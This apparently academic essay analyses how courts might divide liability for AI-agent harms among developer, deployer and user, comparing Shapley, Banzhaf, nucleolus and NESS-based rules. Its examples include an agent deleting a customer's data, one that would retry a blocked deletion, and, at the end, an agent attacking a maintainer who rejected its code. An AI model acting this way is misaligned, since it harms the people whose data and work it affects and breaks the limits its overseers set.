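| Both | – | 1 |
| First only | The second brakes | 0.6 |
| Second only | The first brakes | 0.2 |
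| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

If the first car joins the group first, it raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, an increase of 0.48. If it joins second, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1, an increase of 0.8, so its average is 0.64. The second car adds 0.08 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, for an average of 0.24.

These shares add up to 0.88, not the full probability of 1, because the cars would still have had a 0.12 chance of crashing if both had braked. Mu and Najib do not assign that 0.12 to anyone. They call the remaining 0.88 the "attributable value", and the shares must add up to it.

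How responsibility is divided depends heavily on what we assume about the cars outside the group. *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games* (2024) distinguishes between valuing a group by the best case and by the worst case, given what outsiders might do. If we assumed the worst of a car outside the group, it would not brake, and every entry in the table would be 1. Neither car would add anything to the chance of a crash, so neither would bear any responsibility for a crash that braking would probably have prevented.

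### Harm that nobody could have avoided

The 0.12 is a probability, not a share of the damage. This particular crash either would have happened anyway or would not have. If it caused $100,000 of damage, the 0.12 doesn't justify charging the first car's owner $64,000 and the second's $24,000, and leaving the victim to bear $12,000.

Tort law excludes harm that would have happened anyway, as in *Harris v. ShopKo*. Wright (2003) calls this the "no-worse-off" limitation. But a court that decides facts by what is more likely than not would find that the crash would probably not have happened if both cars had braked, and would make the whole $100,000 recoverable. If it divided that amount in the ratio 0.64 to 0.24, the first owner would owe about $72,700 and the second about $27,300.

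The same standard of proof makes the claim against the second owner hard to prove. If the second car had braked and the first had not, the chance of a crash would still have been 60%. On a strict but-for test, the second car's failure to brake probably made no difference, so its owner would owe nothing. The Shapley calculation gives the second car a share because it counts every increase in risk, including those too small to meet a court's standard of proof.

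Qi and colleagues treat unavoidable outcomes differently. They call a bad outcome "inevitable" if it would also have occurred with humans making all the decisions. If the AI asked for human review and the reviewer got it wrong, they hold the reviewer responsible. If the AI did not ask, they hold both the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for requesting review responsible, even though asking would have changed nothing, because they think an AI should always consider whether human help might reduce the risk. This may be sensible for deciding which part of a system to improve, but as a rule for compensation it would conflict with the no-worse-off limitation, because it makes someone responsible for an omission that did no harm.

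What counts as unavoidable also depends on the baseline. The 0.12 is unavoidable only if the two cars have already reached an icy junction and can only choose whether to brake. Driving more slowly on the approach might have prevented the crash, and leaving either car in the garage would have.

### Does the more capable party deserve more blame?

Both cars did the same thing, but the first receives more than twice as much responsibility. Mu and Najib attribute this to the first car's greater ability to stop. Its brakes would have worked with probability 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the second car. They also consider a version in which the second car is certain to stop if it brakes, and think it reasonable for that car to bear more of the responsibility. With the other numbers unchanged, their formula raises the second car's share from 0.24 to 0.6 and lowers the first car's to 0.4, and all of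 the risk becomes avoidable.

This is partly right. We expect more of a lifeguard than of a weak swimmer when both ignore a drowning child.

But under this rule, a party also gets less blame if it was unable to prevent the harm, even when that inability was its own fault. If the second car has no working brakes, trying to brake would not have helped, so its share is zero. The first car gets 0.8, and the other 0.2 counts as unavoidable. That is acceptable if the brakes failed without warning a moment earlier, but absurd if the owner had known about them for months. The problem is that the calculation starts at the junction and takes the state of the brakes as given.

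An AI company could benefit from the same omission. A deployer that never built a stop button could truthfully say that it could not stop the agent once the deletion began. The remedy is to choose an earlier baseline by comparing the deployer with one that had built the button. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, takes a similar approach. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether a person had a genuine capacity to understand, direct and countermand it in a way that could have prevented the harm. A control that is impractical to use would not be enough to avoid a finding that the model is defective.

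### What could fix the baseline

Ordinary industry practice is an attractive baseline because a court can observe it. But a party that followed that practice matches its baseline exactly, so its marginal contribution is always zero. If most coding tools keep no backups, the deployer in the example owes nothing, and the developer and user pay for the consequences of an industry-wide failure to keep them.

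In a medical version of this problem, a doctor follows standard guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses this case to object to measuring harm against a default action. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor did nothing different and so caused no harm, although the patient was plainly harmed. Richens, Beard and Thompson, whose method the objection targets, reply in *Counterfactual harm* (2022) that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants a comparison with no treatment. They use the guidelines as the baseline in a different case, where a doctor who ought to treat a patient does nothing and the patient dies. For a passing stranger who makes the same omission, the baseline is to do nothing, because the stranger has no duty to treat the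 patient.

Common practice is an especially poor guide when the practice itself relies on AI. Ramakrishnan imagines a diagnostic model that almost all competent doctors use. If a court judges the model's error rate by that of competent doctors, the model can hardly ever fall short, because the court is mostly comparing it with itself. For general-purpose agents, even the comparison group is hard to define. It might be agents with the same architecture, agents doing the same job, or whole systems that include other companies' software. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should ask whether the developer acted reasonably in releasing a model that might behave dangerously. This is a better question, but the court must still decide whether a reasonable developer would have repaired the model, issued a warning or held it back.

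Written standards could make the answer more specific. The Future of Life Institute bill lists factors for a court to consider, including approval of individual actions, adversarial testing, monitoring after release and documentation of known limitations. A court could use such a list to decide what a careful developer would have done, such as making its agent ask before deleting anything or mentioning the fault in its documentation. Under the bill, following industry practice or a voluntary standard would not by itself defeat liability.

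A developer's published safety framework could partly serve the same purpose. If the developer had promised that its agent would ask for permission before every deletion, it could hardly object to having the agent compared with one that did. But a developer that promised nothing would face a lower standard, and one that promised more than the law requires might be penalized for doing so. It seems better to treat such promises as evidence of what was feasible than to let each company set its own baseline.

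A fair baseline can also include only precautions that made sense given what the party knew or should have known at the time. The user may not have known about the fault or the missing backup, so hindsight alone doesn't show that they should have avoided typing "clean up". The developer knew about the deletions, so its baseline can include precautions against them. If the fault had been impossible to foresee, a careful developer would have released the same agent, so the developer would owe nothing. The deployer would owe $65,000 and the user $25,000. The customer would bear the remaining $10,000, which would have been lost even if everyone had taken care.

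### The choice as a moral judgement

Defenders of these methods can reply that the formula isn't meant to choose the baseline. People disagree about what the parties owed one another, and the calculation shows that disagreement. Beckers and colleagues call room for disagreement about the default "a feature" of their definition. Richens and colleagues similarly require the person asking the question to supply the default action, just as someone asking how well a drug works has to say whether the alternative is a placebo or another drug.

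An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how this helps. A self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its designers have allowed drivers ten seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert the driver, Bob, and instead steers into a safety fence, which injures him. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob much more severely. Bob compares it with an alert, because he believes he could have swerved around the obstacle unharmed. They can agree on what the car did and still disagree about whether alerting Bob belongs on the list of options, and about whether he is as good a driver as he thinks. The analysis does not settle that dispute and is not meant to.

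I think this reply is mostly right, but it makes the choice sound more purely moral than it is. Whether Bob could have avoided the obstacle, whether the developer could have repaired the agent in time, and whether the deployer would have read a warning are all factual questions. Logs and tests may help answer them, but evidence cannot decide how much expense and inconvenience the parties should have accepted to protect the customer.

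The percentages also do not show the judgement involved in choosing a baseline. The shares 26.7/31.7/41.7 and 40/40/20 both come from correct Shapley calculations, and both add up to the whole loss (apart from rounding). A judge who saw only the percentages could not tell that one set compares the user with a careful user and the other with someone who stayed away. An expert who presents shares to a court should therefore have to state the baseline for every party and show how the shares change under the main alternatives.

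The court can then ask why the baselines differ. The 41.7 comes from comparing the user with a non-user, while comparing the developer and deployer with more careful versions of themselves. That would be justified if, for example, the user had promised the customer never to run an AI agent on the customer's data, because due care would then have included not using the agent. The original facts include no such promise, so 20 is easier to defend.

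## Choosing the axioms of a fair division

A court that has settled the baselines and accepted a table of hypothetical losses still needs a reason to apply the Shapley value rather than another rule. The usual reason is that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms mentioned earlier. The table of axioms states them precisely and adds a fifth, strong monotonicity. Here $N$ is the set of all parties, $v$ and $w$ are the characteristic functions of two cases, and $\phi_i(v)$ is party $i$'s share in the case described by $v$.

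| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole | $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$ |
| Symmetry | Two parties that add the same harm to every group get the same share | If $v(S \cup i) = v(S \cup j)$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ |
| Null party | A party that adds nothing to any group gets nothing | If $v(S \cup i) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$ |
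| Additivity | Dividing two harms separately gives the same totals as dividing their sum | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ |
| Strong monotonicity | A party that adds at least as much harm to every group in one case as in another gets at least as large a share | If $v(S \cup i) - v(S) \ge w(S \cup i) - w(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w)$ |

Strong monotonicity comes from Peyton Young, who proposed it in 1985. The others are equivalent to Shapley's own conditions of 1953.

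### Money and blame

Game theorists developed these conditions to divide profits and shared costs, where the total is fixed. If three firms run up a bill of $100,000, their shares must add up to $100,000. Compensation also has a fixed total, but blame does not. For example, two burglars who rob a house together are not each half as guilty as one who robs it alone.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, nevertheless adopt efficiency for blame, because they want to divide a group's blame among its members. In their model, the group's blame can be less than 100%, since it depends on how much the group could have lowered the chance of the bad outcome, and it shrinks if coordinating would have been burdensome. They acknowledge that the philosopher Cooper, who thought that some collective responsibility cannot be divided among individuals, would probably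 reject the axiom.

The null-party axiom suits compensation better than moral blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues imagine two drivers who collide at a junction. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash. The other obeyed every rule but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the law-abiding driver. A due-care baseline removes that blame, since speeding is not a form of care, but still assigns none to the driver who ran the stop sign. That result is acceptable for deciding who pays for the cars but poorly suited to judging who behaved badly.

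Symmetry ignores differences in misconduct, which is why Ferey and Dehez added weights. Friedenberg and Halpern instead address part of this problem by including the cost of acting differently in the characteristic function. In their example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone wanted. A member's degree of blame is 0.073 if switching to "yes" would have cost 2,000 units, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. The formula still satisfies symmetry because the different costs make the two situations different. A court could similarly assign more blame for skipping an inexpensive precaution, but malice would be much harder to represent in the characteristic function.

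Additivity works well for harms measured in money, as in the fish-farm example, if both harms have the same baseline. It fails for responsibility measured by the probability of an outcome. Mu and Najib point out that a driver can be partly responsible for a crash, but nobody is responsible for the fact that a crash either happened or didn't.

Mu and Najib state that additivity returns if the two outcomes cannot happen together and some course of action might avoid both, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose an agent can delete a customer's invoices, delete the customer's photographs, or hand the job to a human who has a 45% chance of deleting the invoices, a 45% chance of deleting the photographs and a 10% chance of deleting neither. The agent deletes the invoices. By Mu and Najib's method, its responsibility is 1 for the invoices, since it could have deleted the photographs instead,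 and 0 for the photographs. Its responsibility for losing one or the other is only 0.1, because even the best alternative, handing the job to the human, had a 90% chance of the same result. The numbers don't add up because the method compares each outcome with a different alternative. A court avoids this problem if it holds each party to one standard of due care for both harms.

Strong monotonicity makes a party's share depend only on what that party adds, which can produce odd-looking results. In the committee example, if a member believes that lobbying colleagues would have been less effective, the committee's total blame falls from 0.390 to 0.317, but that member's own blame rises from 0.073 to 0.079. The member's own vote mattered more because less help was available from others.

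Qi and colleagues raise a different worry, taken from earlier work, that an agent that contributes more to a shared task may get more of the blame when the task fails. A developer whose model does nearly all the work shouldn't owe more for that reason alone. A due-care baseline prevents this because it counts only the developer's carelessness.

### Why the axioms lead to one rule

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) restates Shapley's theorem that exactly one rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-party axiom and additivity. The deleted-data example shows why. Half of the $100,000 loss came from the combination of the faulty agent and the missing backup. If that were the only component, the user would be a null party and pay nothing. The developer and deployer would be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would require them to pay $25,000 each. The same reasoning fixes the division of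 every other component, and additivity requires the court to add up the results, which gives 40/40/20 as the only possible division.

Young's theorem derives the same rule from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, without assuming additivity. The proof is by induction on the number of components in the table. With no components, the table is all zeros and everyone pays nothing. For any other table, the proof assumes the theorem holds for tables with fewer components. The user had no part in the $50,000 component, so removing it leaves the user's marginal contributions unchanged and, by strong monotonicity, the user's share as well. The simpler table therefore determines the user's share, and the same argument works for any party missing from at least one component. Parties that belong to every component are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

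Friedenberg and Halpern use Young's version for blame, which is the better choice because additivity is hard to justify for anything other than money. But neither theorem can prove that the axioms are fair. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that four such properties guarantee a "unique and fair" attribution of risk to agents' actions, and *MACIE* (2025), which explains the behaviour of groups of agents, likewise describes an agent's Shapley value as its fair contribution. The mathematics establishes that the attribution is unique, but whether it is fair depends on whether the axioms leave out anything important.

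### When better conduct brings more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a further axiom, performance monotonicity. If a party changes its conduct so that the overall result is at least as good, while everyone else behaves as before, its blame should not rise. They prove that no method can satisfy this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-party axiom.

Their proof needs only two parties, each making one decision. In a version with dollar amounts, neither the developer nor the deployer backs up a customer's data, and the customer loses $200,000. A full backup by either company would have prevented the whole loss. The two are in the same position, so symmetry and efficiency require each to bear $100,000.

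Now suppose the developer had instead supplied a partial backup, which saves $90,000 worth of data but blocks any full backup by the deployer. The loss falls to $110,000. The deployer could not have reduced the loss further, so it is a null party and owes nothing. By efficiency, the developer must bear the whole $110,000. Its share rises by $10,000 even though it reduced the customer's loss by nearly half.

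This is a defect if the aim is to encourage each company to improve its own conduct. But the partial backup is an improvement only because the deployer was careless. If the deployer had been ready to install a full backup, the developer's partial one would have caused a $110,000 loss that the full backup would have prevented. It isn't obvious that a company should get credit for a precaution that disables a better one.

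The Shapley value does satisfy a weaker demand when the baselines stay fixed. A party's share cannot rise if its new conduct causes no more harm than its old conduct, whether the others are careful or careless. This follows from strong monotonicity, because the party's marginal contribution to every group stays the same or falls. A developer that repairs its agent without making anything else worse therefore won't increase its own share. The theorem is most troubling for precautions that interact, such as a safety filter that makes a deployer's monitoring less effective.

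### The simulations

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested several rules in two simulated environments. In the first, two software agents control one figure on an 8-by-8 grid. Agent 1 steers it towards a goal past squares with small or severe penalties, some of which it underestimates. Agent 2 can override a move for a small penalty, and uses a model of Agent 1's behaviour to decide when. The pair performs best when that model is accurate, so a rule that rewards better performance should give Agent 2 the least blame then.

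The Shapley value failed this test, as did the Banzhaf index, which is identical to it for two parties. A rule that passed assigns each agent blame equal to its last marginal contribution, which is the improvement it could have made alone, with the other's behaviour unchanged. The result confirms that the theorem's problem can occur in a less contrived setting, but one grid with two agents doesn't show how often it would arise in practice.

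In the second environment, four agents move through a graph and earn a reward at each step if enough of them choose the lower level, but none ever does. The researchers varied how many had to cooperate, from one to all four, and compared the total blame each rule assigned. When any one agent could have solved the problem alone, last marginal contributions summed to more than the whole shortfall. When at least two were needed, the Banzhaf index assigned more than the whole shortfall, while last marginal contributions summed to zero because no agent could have improved anything alone. Only the Shapley value always assigned exactly 100% of the shortfall.

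### Average participation

Since no rule can have every property, Triantafyllou and colleagues devised a compromise called average participation. For every group of parties, it takes the harm that the group could have avoided and divides this equally among the members that are "pivotal", meaning that they make a difference to at least one group. It then averages the results over all groups:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^n - 1} \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{c_i}{\sum_{j \in S} c_j}\, \Delta_S$$

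Here $\beta_i$ is the blame of party $i$, $\Delta_S$ is the harm that group $S$ could have avoided while the others behaved as they did, and $c_i$ is 1 if party $i$ is pivotal and 0 otherwise (a group without pivotal members adds nothing). The total blame is the average of $\Delta_S$ over all non-empty groups, which never exceeds the whole harm but is often much smaller. In the graph environment, the researchers' weights and thresholds imply that the total falls from 100% to 33%, 13% and then 7% as the minimum number of agents needed rises from one to four.

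In the backup example, the developer's blame falls from $100,000 to about $73,300 when it supplies the partial backup. The rule guarantees such a result only if the same parties are pivotal before and after, and here the deployer stops being pivotal. If the partial backup had saved only $10,000, the developer's blame would have risen to about $126,700. Average participation therefore gives up full compensation without entirely removing the problem it was designed to solve.

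### Blame when the conduct is uncertain

The researchers' other new condition is Blackstone consistency, named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. It requires that a party never receive more blame because its conduct, or anyone else's, is uncertain. One way to satisfy it is to calculate each party's share of the blame under every plausible version of events and assign it the lowest.

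Suppose missing logs leave two possible versions of the deleted-data incident. The developer, deployer and user have shares of 40/40/20 percent in one and 30/30/40 percent in the other. If each party is charged the lower of its two shares, the developer and deployer would each pay $30,000 and the user $20,000. The remaining $20,000 would be charged to nobody.

In the simulations, calculating Shapley shares from a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically over-blamed an agent, and did so more as uncertainty grew. The Blackstone-consistent version never over-blamed anyone, but it assigned less total blame as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information, while the Shapley version assigned more blame overall.

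Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, and the condition is harder to defend for compensation. If the shares determine what the parties pay, the unassigned $20,000 falls on the customer, the one person known to be innocent. A company could also reduce its share by keeping poor logs. Triantafyllou and colleagues recognise that under-blaming can encourage bad behaviour and present their work as a starting point.

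### From average performance to a single event

The 2021 paper scores agents on their expected performance over many possible runs, but a lawsuit usually concerns a single incident. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to particular events. In one of its examples, an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it a minute later if it had still been clean. Chockler and Halpern's older method makes the assassin only half responsible, because preventing the death would have required changing two actions. Under the same method, an assassin who planned no second attempt would be fully responsible.

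The new method makes both assassins fully responsible, so a party cannot reduce its blame by being ready to do more harm. Similarly, a coding agent that would have retried a blocked deletion should not look less responsible than one that would have stopped. But the scores need not add up to 1, so the 2021 theorem still applies. The researchers also proposed a stricter definition of a cause. In simulated card games, they found that correcting for the faults of earlier definitions changed the agents' responsibility scores by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) later used a search algorithm to find the causes faster.

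### Five rules for three harms

The choice of rule matters much more for some harms than for others. The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf introduced to measure voting power, averages a party's marginal contributions over all groups of the other parties, weighting every group equally. The Shapley value averages them over all the orders in which the parties could join, weighting every order equally. The table compares both with last marginal contributions, average participation and the nucleolus. Shares are percentages of the loss, listed in the order developer, deployer, user, with the total in brackets.

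| Rule | Any two careless parties are enough | All three are needed | Original deleted-data example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 33.3 each (100) | 33.3 each (100) | 40, 40, 20 (100) |
| Banzhaf index | 50 each (150) | 25 each (75) | 40, 40, 20 (100) |
| Last marginal contribution | 0 each (0) | 100 each (300) | 70, 80, 40 (190) |
| Average participation | 19 each (57.1) | 33.3 each (100) | 29, 29.8, 24 (82.9) |
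| Nucleolus | 33.3 each (100) | 33.3 each (100) | 40, 40, 20 (100) |

When carelessness by any two of three parties is enough to cause the harm, a party's carelessness makes a difference only if exactly one of the others is also careless. This happens in two of the four possible combinations of the others, so the Banzhaf index gives each party a half. The Shapley value gives each a third, because a party comes second in two of the six orders in which the three could be added. Each party's last marginal contribution is zero, because the other two would have caused the harm anyway. A court could scale the Banzhaf shares down to a third each, but scaling the last marginal contributions would still produce no compensation.

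In the original example, by contrast, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index and the nucleolus all give 40/40/20, because every component of the loss involves only one or two parties. A court with such a case would not have to choose among these three rules.

### The nucleolus

The nucleolus is a rule based on the complaints that groups could make about a division. A group's saving is the harm that its conduct added minus the amount it pays, and a smaller saving means a stronger complaint. The rule makes the smallest saving as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. *Tort Law and the Nucleolus for Liability Problems with Rooted-tree Structure* (Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink, 2019) compares this to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off.

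In the original example, the user's conduct added 40, so the user saves 40 minus its share. The developer and deployer together added 100, and their saving equals the user's share. These two savings always add up to 40, so the smaller one is largest when both are 20, which makes the user's share 20. A similar comparison between the developer and the other two parties then sets the developer's share at 40, which leaves 40 for the deployer.

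When harms follow one another, the nucleolus and the Shapley value can differ. In the earlier chain of losses, the Shapley value assigned $60,000 to the developer, $30,000 to the deployer and $10,000 to the user. The nucleolus assigns them $57,500, $27,500 and $15,000. The user pays half of the final $30,000 loss instead of a third because the nucleolus in effect divides that loss between two sides, the last wrongdoer and everyone earlier in the chain.

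Oishi, van der Laan and van den Brink, in *Axiomatic analysis of liability problems with rooted-tree networks in tort law*, offer a legal reason for this. A victim may find it too expensive to prove how the earlier wrongdoers' contributions differ, so a court might treat those contributions as one indivisible cause and divide the damage per head between that cause and the last wrongdoer. From this they derive a minimum payment for every party and maximum payments for individual parties. They add a consistency condition, which requires that the others' payments stay the same if the last wrongdoer pays and leaves. For branching chains of wrongs, the nucleolus is the only rule that satisfies all these conditions.

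Oishi and colleagues take another condition from Ferey and Dehez, that a party's payment should not depend on damage it had no part in causing. The Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies this condition together with consistency and a weaker minimum payment. No rule satisfies it together with consistency and the stronger minimum.

The condition that the nucleolus gives up is important. Suppose the user's overwriting destroys $90,000 worth of data, and it could not have happened without earlier mistakes by the developer and the deployer, which destroyed nothing themselves. Each of the three pays $30,000 under both the Shapley value and the nucleolus. If the deployer had also destroyed $60,000 worth of other data before the user acted, the Shapley value would still charge the user $30,000, but the nucleolus would charge $45,000. Charging the user more because of damage already done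 conflicts with the ordinary rule that a later wrongdoer is not liable for earlier injuries, which is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value here.

### Counting the parties

All these calculations take the list of parties as given. If a loss needed the failings of a developer, a deployer and a user, each bears a third under the Shapley value. If the developer is instead two firms, one that trained the model and another that released it, and the harm needed a separate failing by each, there are four necessary parties. Each bears a quarter, so the developer's side bears half and the deployer and user pay less, although nobody has behaved differently.

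Splitting a party can also reduce its side's share. If either firm's failing would have been enough to play the developer's part, the two firms bear only 8.3% each:

| How the court counts the developer | Developer's side | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Two firms, both failings needed | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Two firms, either failing enough | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

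Merging or splitting firms also changes the shares. If the deployer and user in the first row were one company, that company would bear 50% instead of a combined 66.7%. In the original deleted-data example, splitting the developer into two necessary firms would raise the developer side's combined share from $40,000 to $50,000. The cloud host in the PocketOS incident raises the same issue.

The simplest remedy is for the court to treat companies under common ownership as one party, calculate the shares, and then divide the group's share among its members. This stops a company's internal structure from affecting what outsiders owe. It is less clear how to treat independent firms with closely connected roles, such as a developer and its data supplier. If the court groups them, each may pay less because it had a partner, but if it treats them separately, the deployer and user may pay less because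 the developer bought its data instead of collecting it.

Weights can achieve the same result in some cases. If both developer firms' failings were necessary for the harm, giving each firm half the weight of the deployer or user returns the developers' combined share to 33.3%. But if either firm's failing alone would have been enough, half weights reduce that share to 6.7%, even further from the original third. A court would have to know how the two failings interacted to choose the right correction.

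Under the Banzhaf index, a party that splits in two keeps the same combined share, a property known as 2-efficiency. With three necessary parties, each has a share of 25%. If the developer splits into two firms, each firm has 12.5%, but the deployer's and user's shares also fall to 12.5% each, and the total drops from 75% to 50%. If the court scales the shares up so that the victim receives full compensation, the developer's side again bears half of the total.

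## Harms that no single party could have prevented

When three parties are all careless and carelessness by any two would have been enough to cause the harm, each can truthfully say that the harm would have happened anyway. Lawyers call such a harm overdetermined, and courts faced this problem long before AI. In a standard example, two campers each fail to put out a campfire. The fires spread, merge and burn down a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. The lodge would still have burned if only one camper had been careless, so the but-for test clears both, and the owner recovers nothing from two people who were obviously careless.

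In a harder example from the Restatement, three people carelessly lean on Paul's car, parked at a mountain lookout, and it rolls over a low kerb and down the mountain. One person's weight could not have moved it, but any two could have. No single person's weight was necessary or sufficient, so a court cannot fix the but-for test just by also counting anything sufficient on its own as a cause.

The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by Hart, Honoré and Mackie, developed a test that handles both examples. Conduct is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning that some set of the conditions actually present was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that conduct. Any two of the people leaning on Paul's car were enough to move it, and none could move it alone, so each of them is a cause. Porter and colleagues use essentially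 this test to decide which actors count as causes.

### From the NESS test to shares

Ferey and Dehez derive shares of liability from the NESS test by restating the legal tests in terms of the characteristic function. A party passes the but-for test if it adds to the harm that all the others would cause without it. It passes the NESS test if it adds to the harm of any group, and the Shapley value averages what it adds across all the groups. If the harm happens either in full or not at all, and no party's carelessness can cancel the effect of another's, a party owes something exactly when it passes the NESS test.

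Ferey and Dehez calculate the shares for Paul's car and for a polluted fish pond. The other shares in the table follow from the same formula:

| Case | Liable under the but-for test | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Two fires, either of which is enough | Nobody | 1/2 each |
| Paul's car, which any two people can move | Nobody | 1/3 each |
| A pond that becomes lethal above 75 units of poison, into which three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 | The firm that poured 50 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
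| A bridge that collapses at 16 units, with a 10-unit train and loads of 6, 3 and 3 | Nobody | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The fish in the pond would have survived without the largest polluter, but that polluter could not have killed them alone. The largest load on the bridge could have brought it down alone, but so could the two small loads together. The but-for test therefore blames the largest polluter but not the largest load, while the Shapley value gives the same shares in both cases. As with the pond, if a faulty agent destroys a customer's data whenever either the deployer or the user is also careless, the but-for test makes only the developer liable. The Shapley value assigns two-thirds of the liability to the developer and a sixth each to the deployer and the user.

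Careless acts can also cancel out. In another of Ferey and Dehez's cases, one person pushes a car with a force of 5, a second pushes with 20, and a third pulls the opposite way with 15. A net force of 10 or more in either direction destroys the car. Without the weakest person, the net force would have been only 5, so only that person is to blame under the but-for test, even though either of the others would have destroyed the car alone. The Shapley value assigns each of the three people a third of the blame.

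Blame is harder to assign for very small contributions. Ferey and Dehez quote the legal scholar Michael Green on asbestos, where a disease might require 100 units of exposure and 21 companies might each have supplied 5. Each company can say that the other 20 supplied enough to cause the disease, and under the Shapley value each owes a 1/21 share. If a further company had supplied half a unit, its share would depend on the exact threshold. If 100 units are enough, adding its half unit never brings a group of companies up to the threshold, so it owes nothing. But if the disease requires 100.4 units, any 21 of the 22 companies supplied enough between them and no 20 did. The small company then owes 1/22, the same as each company that supplied ten times as much.

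No medical evidence could locate a threshold that precisely. Many American states avoid the problem by requiring a minimum level of involvement before a company counts as a cause of an asbestos disease. A court would probably need a similar minimum for AI harms with many minor contributors, such as suppliers of training data.

Omissions can overdetermine a harm too. *Being implicated*, a 2021 philosophy paper, describes three passers-by who each ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam. Lifting the beam takes two people, so none of them could have saved him alone. If due care means stopping to help, the characteristic function is the same as for Paul's car, because the man dies whenever at least two people walk on. Each passer-by therefore has a third of the responsibility.

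### The problem of many hands

The campers and the passers-by all did something wrong, but responsibility is harder to divide when each person's fault is slight or when nobody seems to be at fault. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, introduced the phrase "many hands" for the difficulty of holding any official responsible for a government policy when so many contribute to it. The usual responses relied on rank or on collective responsibility. Thompson rejected both and argued for judging officials personally, by what they caused and whether they acted voluntarily.

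Officials often excuse their actions by saying that someone else would have done the same. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse works for one official, it works for every replacement, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had there been no other sufficient action. This test counts each campfire as a cause. Read literally, though, it still clears the people who leaned on Paul's car, because nobody else's push was sufficient by itself, so the NESS test is the better repair.

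Thompson believes that investigators who apply ordinary standards carefully will find more responsible individuals than they expect. For example, an executive who pleads ignorance can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen it, as long as they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely. Even so, the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can be far greater than the individual faults combined would seem to warrant. Thompson therefore proposes appointing independent, well-informed overseers responsible for finding and correcting flaws in the organisation, so that people will know whom to blame next time if the overseers fail.

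The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) recount. The others were developers dismissing errors as unavoidable bugs, people blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it.

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later reserved the term "problem of many hands" for cases in which it is unreasonable to hold any member of the group morally responsible, according to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The deleted-data example does not qualify because the developer, the deployer and the user each had a clear failing.

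Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* explains how a real case could arise. A group that pools its knowledge may be able to foresee a harm that no member could have foreseen alone. Suppose the developer knows that its agent sometimes confuses storage volumes with similar names, and the deployer knows that its live data and backups have similar names. Neither company can foresee that one mistake will erase both copies, but anyone who knew both facts could.

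### Why AI supply chains have many hands

In an AI supply chain, the information needed to prevent a harm may well stay divided among companies. Reed and colleagues observe that suppliers tend to keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality, and that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact. Components also change after a deployer has chosen them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes base-model updates that introduce errors into a product without the deployer's knowledge and that the deployer cannot reverse. Poor records then make the failure hard to trace, so each company can plausibly blame another.

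AI agents involve more parties, because they rely on tools that outside companies often build and maintain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this perhaps the hardest many-hands problem for agents, since the EU's AI Act does not treat those companies as providers of models or AI systems.

The number of possible contributors is large. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 major model providers and searched public documents for relationships among organisations. It found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents. These links show who supplies, funds or works with whom, but only a handful of the organisations would have contributed to any particular harm. The map leaves out private deals, which may include some of the contracts that matter most in a lawsuit.

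*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries, unless the arrangement itself changes. The paper draws on 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals to derive a checklist of 20 such conditions, and finds 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In the incident it studies, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and the agent's operator could not be identified.

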